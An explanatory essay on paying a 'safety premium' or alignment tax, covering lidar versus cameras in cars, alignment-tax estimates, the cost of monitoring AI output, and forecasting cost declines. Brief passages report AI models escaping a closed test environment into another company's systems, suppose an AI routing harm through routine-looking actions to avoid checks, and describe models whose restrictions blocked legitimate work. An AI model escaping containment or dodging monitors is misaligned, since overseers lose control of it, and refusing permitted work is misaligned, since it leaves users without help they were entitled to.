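# Betting on future cost declines when choosing between safer and cheaper AI architectures

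## Choosing between a safer design and a cheaper one

Developers of safety-critical technology often choose between a design that is expensive today but lets them check that the product is safe and a cheaper one that is ready to sell. If the expensive design is likely to get cheaper, a developer may pay for it early, betting that the extra cost will be temporary. This decision comes up with car sensors, critical software and AI models. A developer who gets it wrong can run out of money or lose the market to a less careful competitor.

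The choice between a safer design and a cheaper one is easiest to see in self-driving cars, where a company has to decide which sensors to use. Cameras are cheap, but they need light, and the software has to estimate distance from pictures. Lidar measures distance directly by timing its own laser pulses, and it works in the dark, but it has been very expensive. Andrew Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* estimates that the sensors and computers on a 2019 car from the robotaxi company Waymo may have cost more than $100,000, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's camera-based system. Lidar prices have fallen a long way since then. A carmaker designing a new model can reasonably expect them to keep falling while the model is on sale, but it can't put off the decision, because the sensor needs a place in the bodywork, a supplier, and software that uses its data.

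Volvo committed early to lidar, making it standard on two electric models, the EX90 and the ES90, after saying that the technology could cut serious crashes by up to 20%, according to CarExpert's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*. It later made the sensor optional and then dropped it. S&P Global's *Volvo reverses lidar commitment for EX90 and ES90 models amid Luminar fallout* cites customer demand and a limited supply of the hardware, which came from Luminar. The software meant to use the sensor never arrived, and Volvo is now paying owners compensation, about $1,900 a car in Norway, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation*. The price of lidar may have affected customer demand, but most of what went wrong had little to do with price.

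Tesla bet the other way in 2016, on cameras and computing power without lidar. The electric carmaker Rivian has taken a middle course. Its R2 is already on the road without lidar, and a version with lidar will not reach customers until 2027. In *Rivian Doesn't Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, Castillo (2026), an R2 owner, thinks cameras have improved so much that Rivian could skip the lidar version. That is one customer's opinion, but it points to a risk that if a company promises the safer part for later, people may no longer want it by the time it is ready.

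### What the extra money buys

The *safety premium* is the extra cost of the safer design over the cheaper one. For a carmaker, it includes the sensor, the changes to the roof and the engineers who write the software, so the supplier's invoice covers only part of it.

"Architecture" here loosely means a choice that a developer makes early and that later work builds on. Examples include the choice of a car's sensors and of how its software divides up the job of driving. In AI systems, it also includes the internal design of a model and the checks that a developer builds around it, such as a second model that reads the first one's output.

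A *verifiable design* is one whose safe behaviour people can show by proof, independent measurement or inspection, not only by its record so far. For example, Miller explains that Waymo keeps perception and planning in separate networks, so after a mistake its engineers can find out whether the system misread the scene or made a poor decision about it. Tesla's software turns camera images into driving commands with no such division. If the car brakes, it may have been for a red light, a pedestrian or a missing manhole cover, and Miller says nobody can tell which.

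A short record tells us little about rare failures. A system that fails once in every hundred uses has about a 60% chance of getting through its first fifty without a failure (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, a post on the cost of making AI safe, argues that if a bad outcome with a 1% chance never happened, that doesn't mean it was right not to prepare for it. Longer records are more informative, but people are exposed to the risk of failure while those records accumulate.

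*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* draws a related distinction between checking an output and checking the process that produced it. Test drives mostly check outputs, while inspecting the planning network separately is closer to checking the process. The essay treats much of AI alignment, meaning getting AI systems to try to do what people want, as a matter of coping when people can rely less on checking outputs. If that's right, designs with a checkable process should be worth more where people have trouble judging the results.

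A verifiable design can still be unsafe. A car with cleanly separated software can drive badly, although its engineers will have an easier time finding out why. Tesla's undivided network could in principle drive better than any rival, but Tesla would struggle to demonstrate this except by driving. Mathematical proof has a similar limit because it covers only what is in the specification, the precise written statement of what the system must do. If the specification omits pedestrians, the proof does not show that the car is safe for them.

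An Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a dark street with a bicycle. The car had lidar, which works in the dark, and a better sensor would have made no difference. Rohin Shah's newsletter *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019) summarizes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which are nearly all about software. Uber's system made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier movements in working out a new path. In the last seconds it also delayed its planned braking by one second, a feature Uber had added to avoid swerving or stopping hard on false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own safety features. The company later fixed these problems by changing the software and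 turning Volvo's features back on.

A developer that pays more for a safer design should know what it is paying for. Lidar can prevent some crashes directly, provided that the software acts on what it detects. Separating perception from planning can prevent them only indirectly, by producing evidence that someone then uses to find faults before customers do.

The alternative is a *deployment-first strategy*, in which a company ships the design that is ready and affordable now and adds safety as problems and revenue appear. Miller lays out Tesla's serious argument for this strategy. Cheaper cars sell in larger numbers, more cars collect more driving data, more data makes for better neural networks, and better networks sell more cars. By 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of data from cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million miles of automated driving.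 A company can also learn from its customers about dangers that no designer thought of. The argument holds only if the failures along the way are tolerable and the company can fix them afterwards, which varies a great deal between products.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the safety premium the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He described a tension between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, which he called the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

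Christiano credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put a number on it two years earlier, in a text now available as the Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time*. Yudkowsky imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The careful project, Yudkowsky proposes, will take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. (The two-year limit matters only if the reckless project needs more than four years.)

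The 50% is based on analogy, not measurement. Yudkowsky points to space probes that nobody can repair after launch, hospital equipment, and NASA projects that produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also lists where the time would go in an AI project: adding parts for transparency and monitoring, building a separate AI to inspect the first one, testing for longer, having people approve major actions, and avoiding large opaque networks where the designers need to trust what is going on. The underlying argument is that engineers who don't know which part will fail have to strengthen all of them. That is expensive, but it also suggests that the premium should fall as they understand the system better.

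Later definitions are broader. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. It places the tax on a range from "No Tax", where the aligned system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one, to "Max Tax", where aligning the system destroys all of its performance. Real cases presumably fall in between. Shah describes the tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and notes that in Christiano's scheme it applies only to alignment, not to the separate job of making AI competent. "Safety premium" is the wider term because it also applies to cars and operating systems.

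*The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that the tax could be negative, meaning that alignment might make a system more capable. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* quotes early results in that direction from a paper by the AI company Anthropic on training language models with human ratings. Small models got worse on many tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better on some of them. The post also gives the sceptic's reply that this training provides no safety worth mentioning, so the results don't show how large the tax on real safety would be. The dispute matters less for the present question, because if a safety measure has a negative tax from the start, developers will adopt it without having to bet on future cost declines.

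Where the tax is positive, Christiano suggests either paying it or reducing it. Companies and governments may care enough to pay it voluntarily, or they may agree to pay it together so that the careful ones don't lose out to the rest. Research can reduce the tax by bringing the aligned system's performance closer to that of the unaligned one. Researchers can make existing methods easier to align, or they can improve methods that are already easy to align but not yet competitive. As an example of the second approach, Christiano described a choice between architectures in which developers could build AI out of models and inferences that people understand, or optimise opaque black boxes. Someone who thinks the understandable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by improving it.

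### Paying early because the cost should fall

A developer betting on falling costs pays the premium for a safer design now because it expects the premium to shrink through its own research, other people's research, mass production or cheaper computing. It doesn't need goodwill to cover the full premium forever, but it does need enough money to survive until the premium shrinks, and its forecast has to be correct.

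The average extra cost of a safer design depends on how quickly that cost falls. Suppose a sensor adds $1,000 to the cost of each car in the first year, and the carmaker sells the same number of cars each year for six years. If the extra cost falls by 25% a year, it averages about $548 per car over the six years. If it falls by only 5% a year, the average is about $883. A manager who looks only at the first year's price will reject some designs that the company could afford.

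But the same numbers also support waiting. With the 25% fall, a carmaker that leaves the sensor out for three years and then fits it will spend about 70% less on it over the six years. Half of its cars will never have the sensor unless it retrofits them by adding the part after sale. A rapid fall in price therefore isn't enough to justify committing early. The developer must also stand to lose something by waiting: accidents in the meantime, an expensive retrofit, or a cheap design so entrenched that switching away from it costs too much.

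The decision depends on how large the safer design's premium is, what drives it, how fast it will fall, and what the developer would lose by waiting. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* points out that people learn the true size of the premium only in retrospect, once they know what mistakes they made, so the developer has to choose using estimates.

Four real cases are more informative than invented numbers. Carmakers can choose between lidar, a manufactured sensor, and cameras, which are already cheap. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, requires a great deal of skilled work before the software ships. Developers of AI systems can spend extra computing power on checking what a model does, an expense that recurs every time the model runs. They can also build models whose inner workings people can inspect, but these models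 may be less capable.

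## What the safer design costs extra

A developer has to break a safety premium into its parts before forecasting it, because each part falls for different reasons, if it falls at all. Five parts cover most cases: one-off development, cost per unit, running cost, lost performance and delay. For example, lidar software is a one-off cost, each lidar sensor is a cost per unit, and checking an AI model's output is a running cost.

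### Development, running cost and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, published soon after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the extra burden of aligning an AI model into three parts. The *development tax* is the effort of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned enough to release. The *performance tax* is whatever the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one. A carmaker would also have to count a cost per unit, but Leike's list has none because copying a model costs almost nothing.

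Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that work would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Alignment could therefore become a smaller share of the total cost as a developer builds bigger models, although Leike thinks companies will spend more on aligning an expensive model. Sales volume has a similar effect for a carmaker. If lidar software costs $50 million to write, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each car when the company sells 50,000 cars and $50 when it sells a million.

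A developer with a fixed stock of chips can do more safety research only by giving up some other use of them, which is easy to miss when adding up development costs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. To double the safety share, the lab could take five percentage points from customers, who would lose a ninth of their computing and get worse service. It could instead take them from capability research, which would slow down by about 5%, since in Gan's main scenario the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work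 Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Each day of delay costs a company the revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model. The alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, and Leike writes that OpenAI later cut this to about three by reusing data and code. But new delays can appear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The 20% overhead is a running cost, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it.

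A design can be affordable and capable and still arrive too late. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates schemes that train the best current AIs to have human values as very good on performance and fairly good on cost, but says they would probably take longer to get working than other proposals. Cheaper chips would do little to shorten that delay.

### Putting a price on lost performance

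Researchers often measure lost performance as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. But a developer can't add a drop in test scores to a cost in dollars.

Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, the model can use the extra computing to produce several answers, of which the best is kept. If the aligned model always needs two attempts to match the unaligned model's one, the tax is 100%. A company that buys this extra computing has recovered the lost performance, so it should count the computing as a running cost and not count the performance loss as well.

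The post's other example overstates the tax. Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40% for a model that needs four attempts on 10% of its tasks. But the unaligned model also attempts those tasks once, so only three attempts are extra, and the tax is 30%.

The conversion fails when more computing doesn't help. A model that refuses a request will probably refuse it on the fourth attempt too. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, launched with cautious restrictions that prevented some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike notes that they also differed in other ways. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the security blog Cisco Talos, similarly complains that newer models' restrictions hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack. A team in that position needs a different model,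 because more attempts won't help.

An average across tasks can hide a large loss on one of them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that after a small language model was trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers, its performance stayed within five points on an extraction task, fell slightly on a task involving the JSON data format, and fell sharply on a routing task. This is only one model with artificial training data, but a developer whose customers mostly need routing would badly underestimate the loss in performance by looking at the average.

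The estimated premium also depends on the baseline. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike explains that raw models are hard to use because they aren't trying to help, and adds that the comparison leaves out the cost of content restrictions. Alignment training looks like good value when compared with a raw model that few customers want. A developer working out a premium should use as its baseline the cheaper product that a competitor would sell.

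### When prices fall and the ratio doesn't

Suppose a job uses $10 of computing, and checking the answer uses as much computing as the job. The checked job costs $20. If computing prices then fall by 90%, the job and the check cost $1 each. The extra cost of checking has dropped from $10 to $1, but a rival who skips the check still pays half as much.

Some buyers will care only about the dollars. A law firm that could lose thousands from a wrong answer won't mind paying another $1, but a company that runs ten million routine jobs a month will notice paying $20 million instead of $10 million. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, especially for customers whose software calls a model over the internet, because they can switch suppliers easily.

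Cheaper computing doesn't change the ratio between the cost of the job and the cost of the check, as long as both benefit from it. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a chip that OpenAI designed to run models faster and with less power. If OpenAI runs its monitors on the same chip, both costs fall together.

The ratio will shrink only if somebody finds a better method. If a much smaller model could do the checking with a tenth of the computing, the checked job in the example would cost $11 before the price fall and $1.10 after it. Researchers are also looking for training methods that harm performance less. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes limiting the changes that safety training makes to a model, so that they interfere less with its general skills.

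*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further and calls the alignment tax a design choice, which developers can reduce or remove with wider networks, better-chosen training data or a different architecture. The evidence on width is weaker than it looks. In five model families, test scores that had moved in opposite directions moved together once the researchers divided them by each model's width. But dividing two sets of scores by the same growing number tends to make them move together anyway.

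The total bill can also rise while the ratio stays the same if people use more computing. Zhao (2026), in *“AI安全”的市场意义* (roughly, "What 'AI safety' means for the market"), reports a Barclays forecast that monitoring will add $44 billion to the AI industry's computing costs in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028, about 18% of the basic cost in both years. Barclays applies OpenAI's 20% across the industry, leaving out the first stage of training, which OpenAI's monitoring rules don't cover. Applying that figure to OpenAI's competitors is a bold assumption.

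### Spending heavily on a few actions

Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) that fewer than 1% of an AI system's tasks may carry the catastrophic risk. If so, a company could use a very expensive safeguard for those tasks and ordinary ones for the rest. Suppose each action costs $1, and one in 1,000 needs a safeguard that raises its cost to $100. Then 1,000 actions cost $1,099 instead of $1,000, about 10% more.

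Leike does a similar calculation for AI systems that carry out alignment research. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

Gooen's estimate works only if a dangerous action takes about as much computing as any other. Moving a company's customer database probably takes far more computing than answering an email. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions use 1% of the computing, making them 100 times as expensive roughly doubles the total bill.

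The developer also has to know which actions are dangerous. Gooen thinks that some are fairly obvious, such as work on developing and deploying new frontier models, and that companies can learn to recognise more. But any program that selects dangerous actions will make mistakes, and false alarms get expensive when danger is rare. If 1,000 of a million actions are dangerous, a selector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 950 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones. If every flagged action gets treatment that costs 100 times as much, the total cost rises by about 108%, compared with about 10% if the selector made no mistakes. To keep the increase near 20%, the selector can flag only about one harmless action in 1,000. Running the selector on every action adds a further cost.

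The selector in this example misses 50 dangerous actions. Catching 95% may be well worth the money if the company can usually repair the damage from a missed action, but 50 misses is far too many if a single one could cause a catastrophe. The misses also may not be random, because an AI system trying to avoid the expensive check has a reason to do harm through actions that look routine.

Gooen also suggests routing critical steps through a few trusted agents, much as companies limit who can use the bank account. If only the expensive agents have the password to the customer database, nobody needs to judge each request to it. This requires that the cheaper agents can't get in some other way, which is hard to guarantee. Constantin reports that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, they found their way out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging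 Face, a company that hosts AI code.

Gooen accepts that the plan fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be. When a reader asked how the top few percent of tasks would be ranked, Gooen gave the example that robustness matters for a company's main database, and more so if the database belongs to a nuclear weapons programme. People can often judge those stakes in advance. This is much harder when harm builds up from many small actions, such as slightly bad advice to millions of people or minor flaws in a lot of ordinary code. A developer worried about that kind of harm can't save much by using the safer design selectively.

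### A premium that grows with capability

The examples so far keep the product the same while prices change. AI systems also become more capable, and a check that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the premium as a function of capability. Each level of capability requires a certain investment in safety to avert the risk. The required tax is the ratio of that investment to the investment in capability, with both measured in the same units, such as dollars or months of research. If developers have put $100 million into capability and need to put $10 million into safety, the required tax at that level is 10%.

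Some problems are *once-and-done*, meaning that after researchers find a solution, everyone can keep using it cheaply. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials even in much larger buildings than the original designers had in mind. Other problems are *ongoing* and need continual work. Computer security is one of these, because advances in computing give attackers new ways in. Cotton-Barratt expects many problems to be a mixture. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals but still make communication slightly less efficient.

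The required tax usually starts low, because a weak technology can't do much harm. Cotton-Barratt expects it to peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe, then settle at a long-run level. Whether people can agree to pay probably depends most on the height of the peak, then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, but one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. For AI, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

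This is a conceptual model, and nobody has measured the curve for AI. Cotton-Barratt also points out that the curve is different for each level of risk people are willing to accept. When researchers understand a problem well, these curves lie close together. For AI they may be far apart, because researchers may have little idea how hard the problem is, so a developer should be suspicious of any single forecast of the premium.

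The premium for safety can rise even as computing gets cheaper, if checks need much more computing. In the earlier example, the check used as much computing as the $10 job. Suppose computing becomes 90% cheaper, but the new models are so capable that a good enough check takes 20 times as much computing as the job. The job now costs $1 and the check costs $20, so the absolute premium has doubled. Delay can also increase again. Leike warns that the techniques behind the cut from nine months to three will stop working at some point, for instance when models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

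Cheaper computing can even make the safety problem worse, by encouraging developers to build more capable systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing between safety and performance:

- performance = B × (computing for performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here "safety" means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and θ describes how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If a developer multiplies both computing budgets by c, safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the budgets improves safety by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and reduces it by about 29% if θ is 2. When identical developers compete, the model predicts that cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues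 had much less evidence on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does, so it's unclear from the model which case applies to advanced AI.

AI may also change the cost of safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment too. The required tax should fall if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, and will rise if capability research speeds up more.

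### A checklist for the premium

A developer can go through the premium item by item and ask what would have to change for each cost to fall.

| Part of the premium | What drives it | Can the developer expect it to fall? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off development | Skilled labour, research computing, and the number of sales that share the cost | Per sale, yes, if sales grow or teams can reuse their work. A new kind of system may need new research. |
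| Cost per unit | Materials, manufacturing methods and production volume | Often, if production grows. The history of the part's price is the best guide. |
| Running cost in dollars | The price of computing and the amount of checking | Per job, yes, if computing gets cheaper and the amount of checking stays the same. Heavier use can still raise the total. |
| Running cost as a ratio | The checking method and the share of work it covers | Only if someone finds a better method or a reliable way to check less. More capable systems may need more checking. |
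| Lost performance | The training method and the restrictions on use | Sometimes, through research. Cheaper computing helps only where extra attempts recover the loss. |
| Delay | The number of steps that must happen in order, and the team's experience with them | Yes, with practice, until a new generation of systems needs different methods. |

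## Forecasting how fast the extra cost falls

Forecasters usually extend a cost's past trend by assuming either that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year or that it falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. The second rule is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. The two rules often give almost the same forecast, but under Wright's law the cost falls only if people keep buying the product.

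### Two rules that are hard to tell apart

Wright's law is:

c(x) = c₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, and c₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was x₀. The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%, and a sensor that costs $1,000 after a million units should cost $800 after two million and $640 after four million.

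The alternative rule is c(t) = c₀ × (1 − d)^t, where t is the number of years and d is the fraction by which the cost falls each year. Researchers often call it Moore's law, because it generalises Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years.

Learning rates differ a lot between products. The estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) imply learning rates of about 45% for transistors, 23% for solar modules, 17% for laser diodes and only 5% for wind turbines. A developer therefore can't assume a typical rate, such as 20%, for a new component.

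When cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues put b at 0.380 and the growth of cumulative production at 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two gives a predicted fall in the logarithm of the price of 0.121 a year, or about 11%, which matches the fall they measured directly. The price history alone is therefore not enough to tell which rule produced it. Yearly sales fluctuate, but cumulative production grows much more steadily, so the fluctuations are little help in telling the rules apart.

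The two rules give different forecasts when sales stop growing. Suppose a company has made a million sensors, half of them in the past year, and its learning rate is 20%. If cumulative production keeps doubling every year, both rules predict that the cost per sensor will fall 49% in three years. If sales stay flat and the company makes 500,000 sensors in each of those years, the yearly rule still predicts a 49% fall, while Wright's law predicts 26%.

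It's also unclear how far production causes costs to fall. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production, and Lafond and colleagues cite research on products that improved a great deal before anyone made many of them. This matters most to a company or government that hopes to bring a price down by buying early, because its purchases won't achieve that if the price would have fallen on the same schedule anyway.

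### A learning rate for lidar

Hesai, a Chinese company and the largest maker of long-range car lidar, publishes enough figures for a rough estimate of how fast its prices are falling. For the second quarter of 2026, Hesai (2026) reported product revenue of RMB 859.7 million and shipments of 628,275 lidars, or about RMB 1,370 ($200) each. That is 31% less than the average of about RMB 1,990 a year earlier. The figures in its annual results (Hesai, 2026) imply a steeper fall between 2024 and 2025. Hesai's most recent figures are in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

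| Period | Product revenue (RMB million) | Lidars shipped | RMB per lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,966.3 | 501,889 | 3,918 |
| 2025 | 2,982.9 | 1,620,406 | 1,841 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 699.4 | 352,095 | 1,986 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 859.7 | 628,275 | 1,368 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 790.1 | 441,398 | 1,790 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (lidar business only) | 973.5 | 729,673 | 1,334 |

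To estimate b, a forecaster also needs cumulative shipments, and these results go back only to 2024. Lafond and colleagues fill this kind of gap by dividing the first year's production by its growth rate. Hesai's shipments grew by 223% in 2025, so the method suggests that it had shipped about 225,000 lidars before 2024. On that basis, cumulative shipments multiplied by 3.23 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, while the average price fell to 0.470 of its earlier level:

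b = −ln(0.470) ÷ ln(3.23) ≈ 0.64

The learning rate is then about 36%. But the same calculation from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 gives a b of 0.33 and a learning rate of about 20%, because cumulative shipments grew by a factor of 2.43 while the price fell by only a quarter.

The guess about early shipments affects the first estimate more than the second. The first learning rate would be 30% if Hesai had shipped nothing before 2024 and 42% if it had shipped 500,000 units. The second would stay between 19% and 22%, because the early units are a smaller share of the total.

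These two rates lead to very different price forecasts for a carmaker planning several years ahead. After three more doublings, when Hesai has shipped about 33 million lidars, a learning rate of 36% implies a price of about RMB 350, and a rate of 20% implies about RMB 670. Each rate comes from only two data points. The recent one is probably the safer guide, but it covers only a year.

Some of the fall may also come from Hesai selling a larger share of cheap models, which lowers its average price even if no model gets cheaper. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a RMB 3,000 lidar and a RMB 1,000 lidar, for an average of RMB 2,000. If it then sells three cheap ones for every expensive one, the average drops to RMB 1,500, but a carmaker that needs the expensive model still pays RMB 3,000. Hesai itself has moved into cars that sell for less than RMB 100,000, and it also supplies lidars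 for robot lawnmowers.

Price competition can also mislead a forecaster, because a supplier may cut its price without cutting its costs, then raise it again after a rival goes out of business. Hesai's 2025 accounts show little sign of this. Its cost of revenues per lidar shipped fell by about 54% from 2024, almost the same percentage as its average price. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, slipped only from 42.6% to 41.8%. Cheaper models could account for some of the fall in cost as well.

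Including revenue from other products has the opposite effect and lowers the estimated learning rate. Hesai now also sells motorised joints for robots and a camera system for making 3D models of places. Dividing all of its product revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by lidar shipments gives an average of RMB 1,441, which reduces the learning rate for the past year from 20% to about 15%. Hesai began reporting lidar revenue separately in time to prevent this mistake, but the second-quarter average of RMB 1,370 still includes revenue from some robot joints, so it is slightly too high.

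Even with a good estimate of b, the forecaster has to predict how many lidars people will buy. In March 2026 Hesai expected to ship 3 to 3.5 million that year. It shipped 1.83 million in the first nine months, so reaching even 3 million would require 1.17 million in the last quarter, 60% more than in the third. It expects revenue to grow by only 3–8% over the same period. Its finance chief explained that several carmakers, including some of Hesai's customers, had cut their sales targets (Liu 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, roughly "Third-quarter revenue up 34.3%, lidar shipments up more than 60%"). At the pace of the past four quarters, Hesai's cumulative shipments would take about 20 months to double, or about a year if shipments keep growing by 65% a year.

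### How accurate these forecasts have been

Researchers test forecasting rules by *hindcasting*. They pick a past date, forecast costs using only earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules this way on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but its lead was so small that *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes it as roughly tied with a rule that assumes a constant yearly fall.

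Lafond and colleagues compared the same two rules on 51 technologies and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Their hindcasts gave Wright's law the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. A company that has to guess its industry's future production will make larger errors with Wright's law than those in the test. For an ordinary forecast with no change of policy, Lafond and colleagues consider the yearly rule simpler and almost as accurate.

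Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the cost follows a trend but receives a random shock every year, and the shocks don't cancel out. The expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is then approximately:

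K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K measures how much the yearly change varies, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the second from a small error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with each year ahead. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the second term is twice the first.

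The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because one unusually large fall in cost tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the errors matched the model well.

The corrected model gives wide ranges even for solar modules, one of the best-known success stories in the history of technology. Module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with. With their figures, the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, compared with $0.82 in 2013, but the range that should contain the true price 95% of the time runs from about $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

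The tests also leave out most of the failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full period. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a developer choosing a safer design doesn't yet know which group it will belong to. The published forecast errors are therefore smaller than the errors that developer should expect.

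Nuclear power was one of the 13. The cost of electricity from new US plants doubled or tripled over the decades that Farmer and Lafond plot, while solar modules, which came into use at about the same time, became more than 2,000 times cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of roughly three. The price of coal rose and fell over 150 years without any long-term trend.

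Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and that this has affected the price of both coal and nuclear power. If each new generation of a product has to meet a stricter standard, its cost can rise even while the cost of meeting the old standard falls. The same distinction applies to the safety premium, so a developer should decide whether it is forecasting the cost of meeting a fixed standard or a rising one before it looks at any price history.

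The errors go in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts more than 11 years ahead, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than the trend predicted, though few of their price histories were long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models predicted smaller cost reductions than occurred. A cautious developer therefore has no general correction to apply, such as halving every predicted fall.

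### The price of AI computing

AI prices have fallen much faster than the price of lidar, but the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took scores that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks, or standard tests, and tracked the lowest price at which a customer could later get the same score. The price of matching GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

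A company that budgets for the higher figure but gets the lower one will need 100 times its planned budget after one year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the estimates cover April 2023 to March 2025 and that the fastest falls came near the end of that period. Epoch AI is less sure that the fastest falls will continue.

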